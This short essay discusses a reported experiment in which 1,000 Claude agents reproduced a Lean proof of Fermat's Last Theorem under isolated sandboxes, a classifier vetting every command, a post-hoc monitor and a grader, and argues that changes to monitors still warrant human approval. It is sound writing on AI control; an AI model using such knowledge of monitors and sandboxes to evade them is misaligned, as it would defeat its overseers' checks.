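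A lab can extend what agents may do alone much faster where mistakes are easy to catch and contain. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents at Anthropic reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterward. Agents could submit work to the shared code, where a grader checked it.

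The separate sandboxes also made the team more dependable. When the researchers ran about 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

Nobl9 argues that supervising each action individually makes agents useless, which is true if people do the supervising. At one action a minute, 1,000 agents would take about 1.7 million actions in 28.7 hours. The experiment shows that automated checks on individual actions can keep up at this scale.

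The researchers call it a toy experiment, and its task was unusually well suited to autonomy. The proof language Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow logically, and a bad proof harms nobody. Training code and monitors have no such checker, and most of their faults are harder to contain. A lab could reasonably let 1,000 agents write proofs overnight while requiring a person to approve a one-line change to a monitor.
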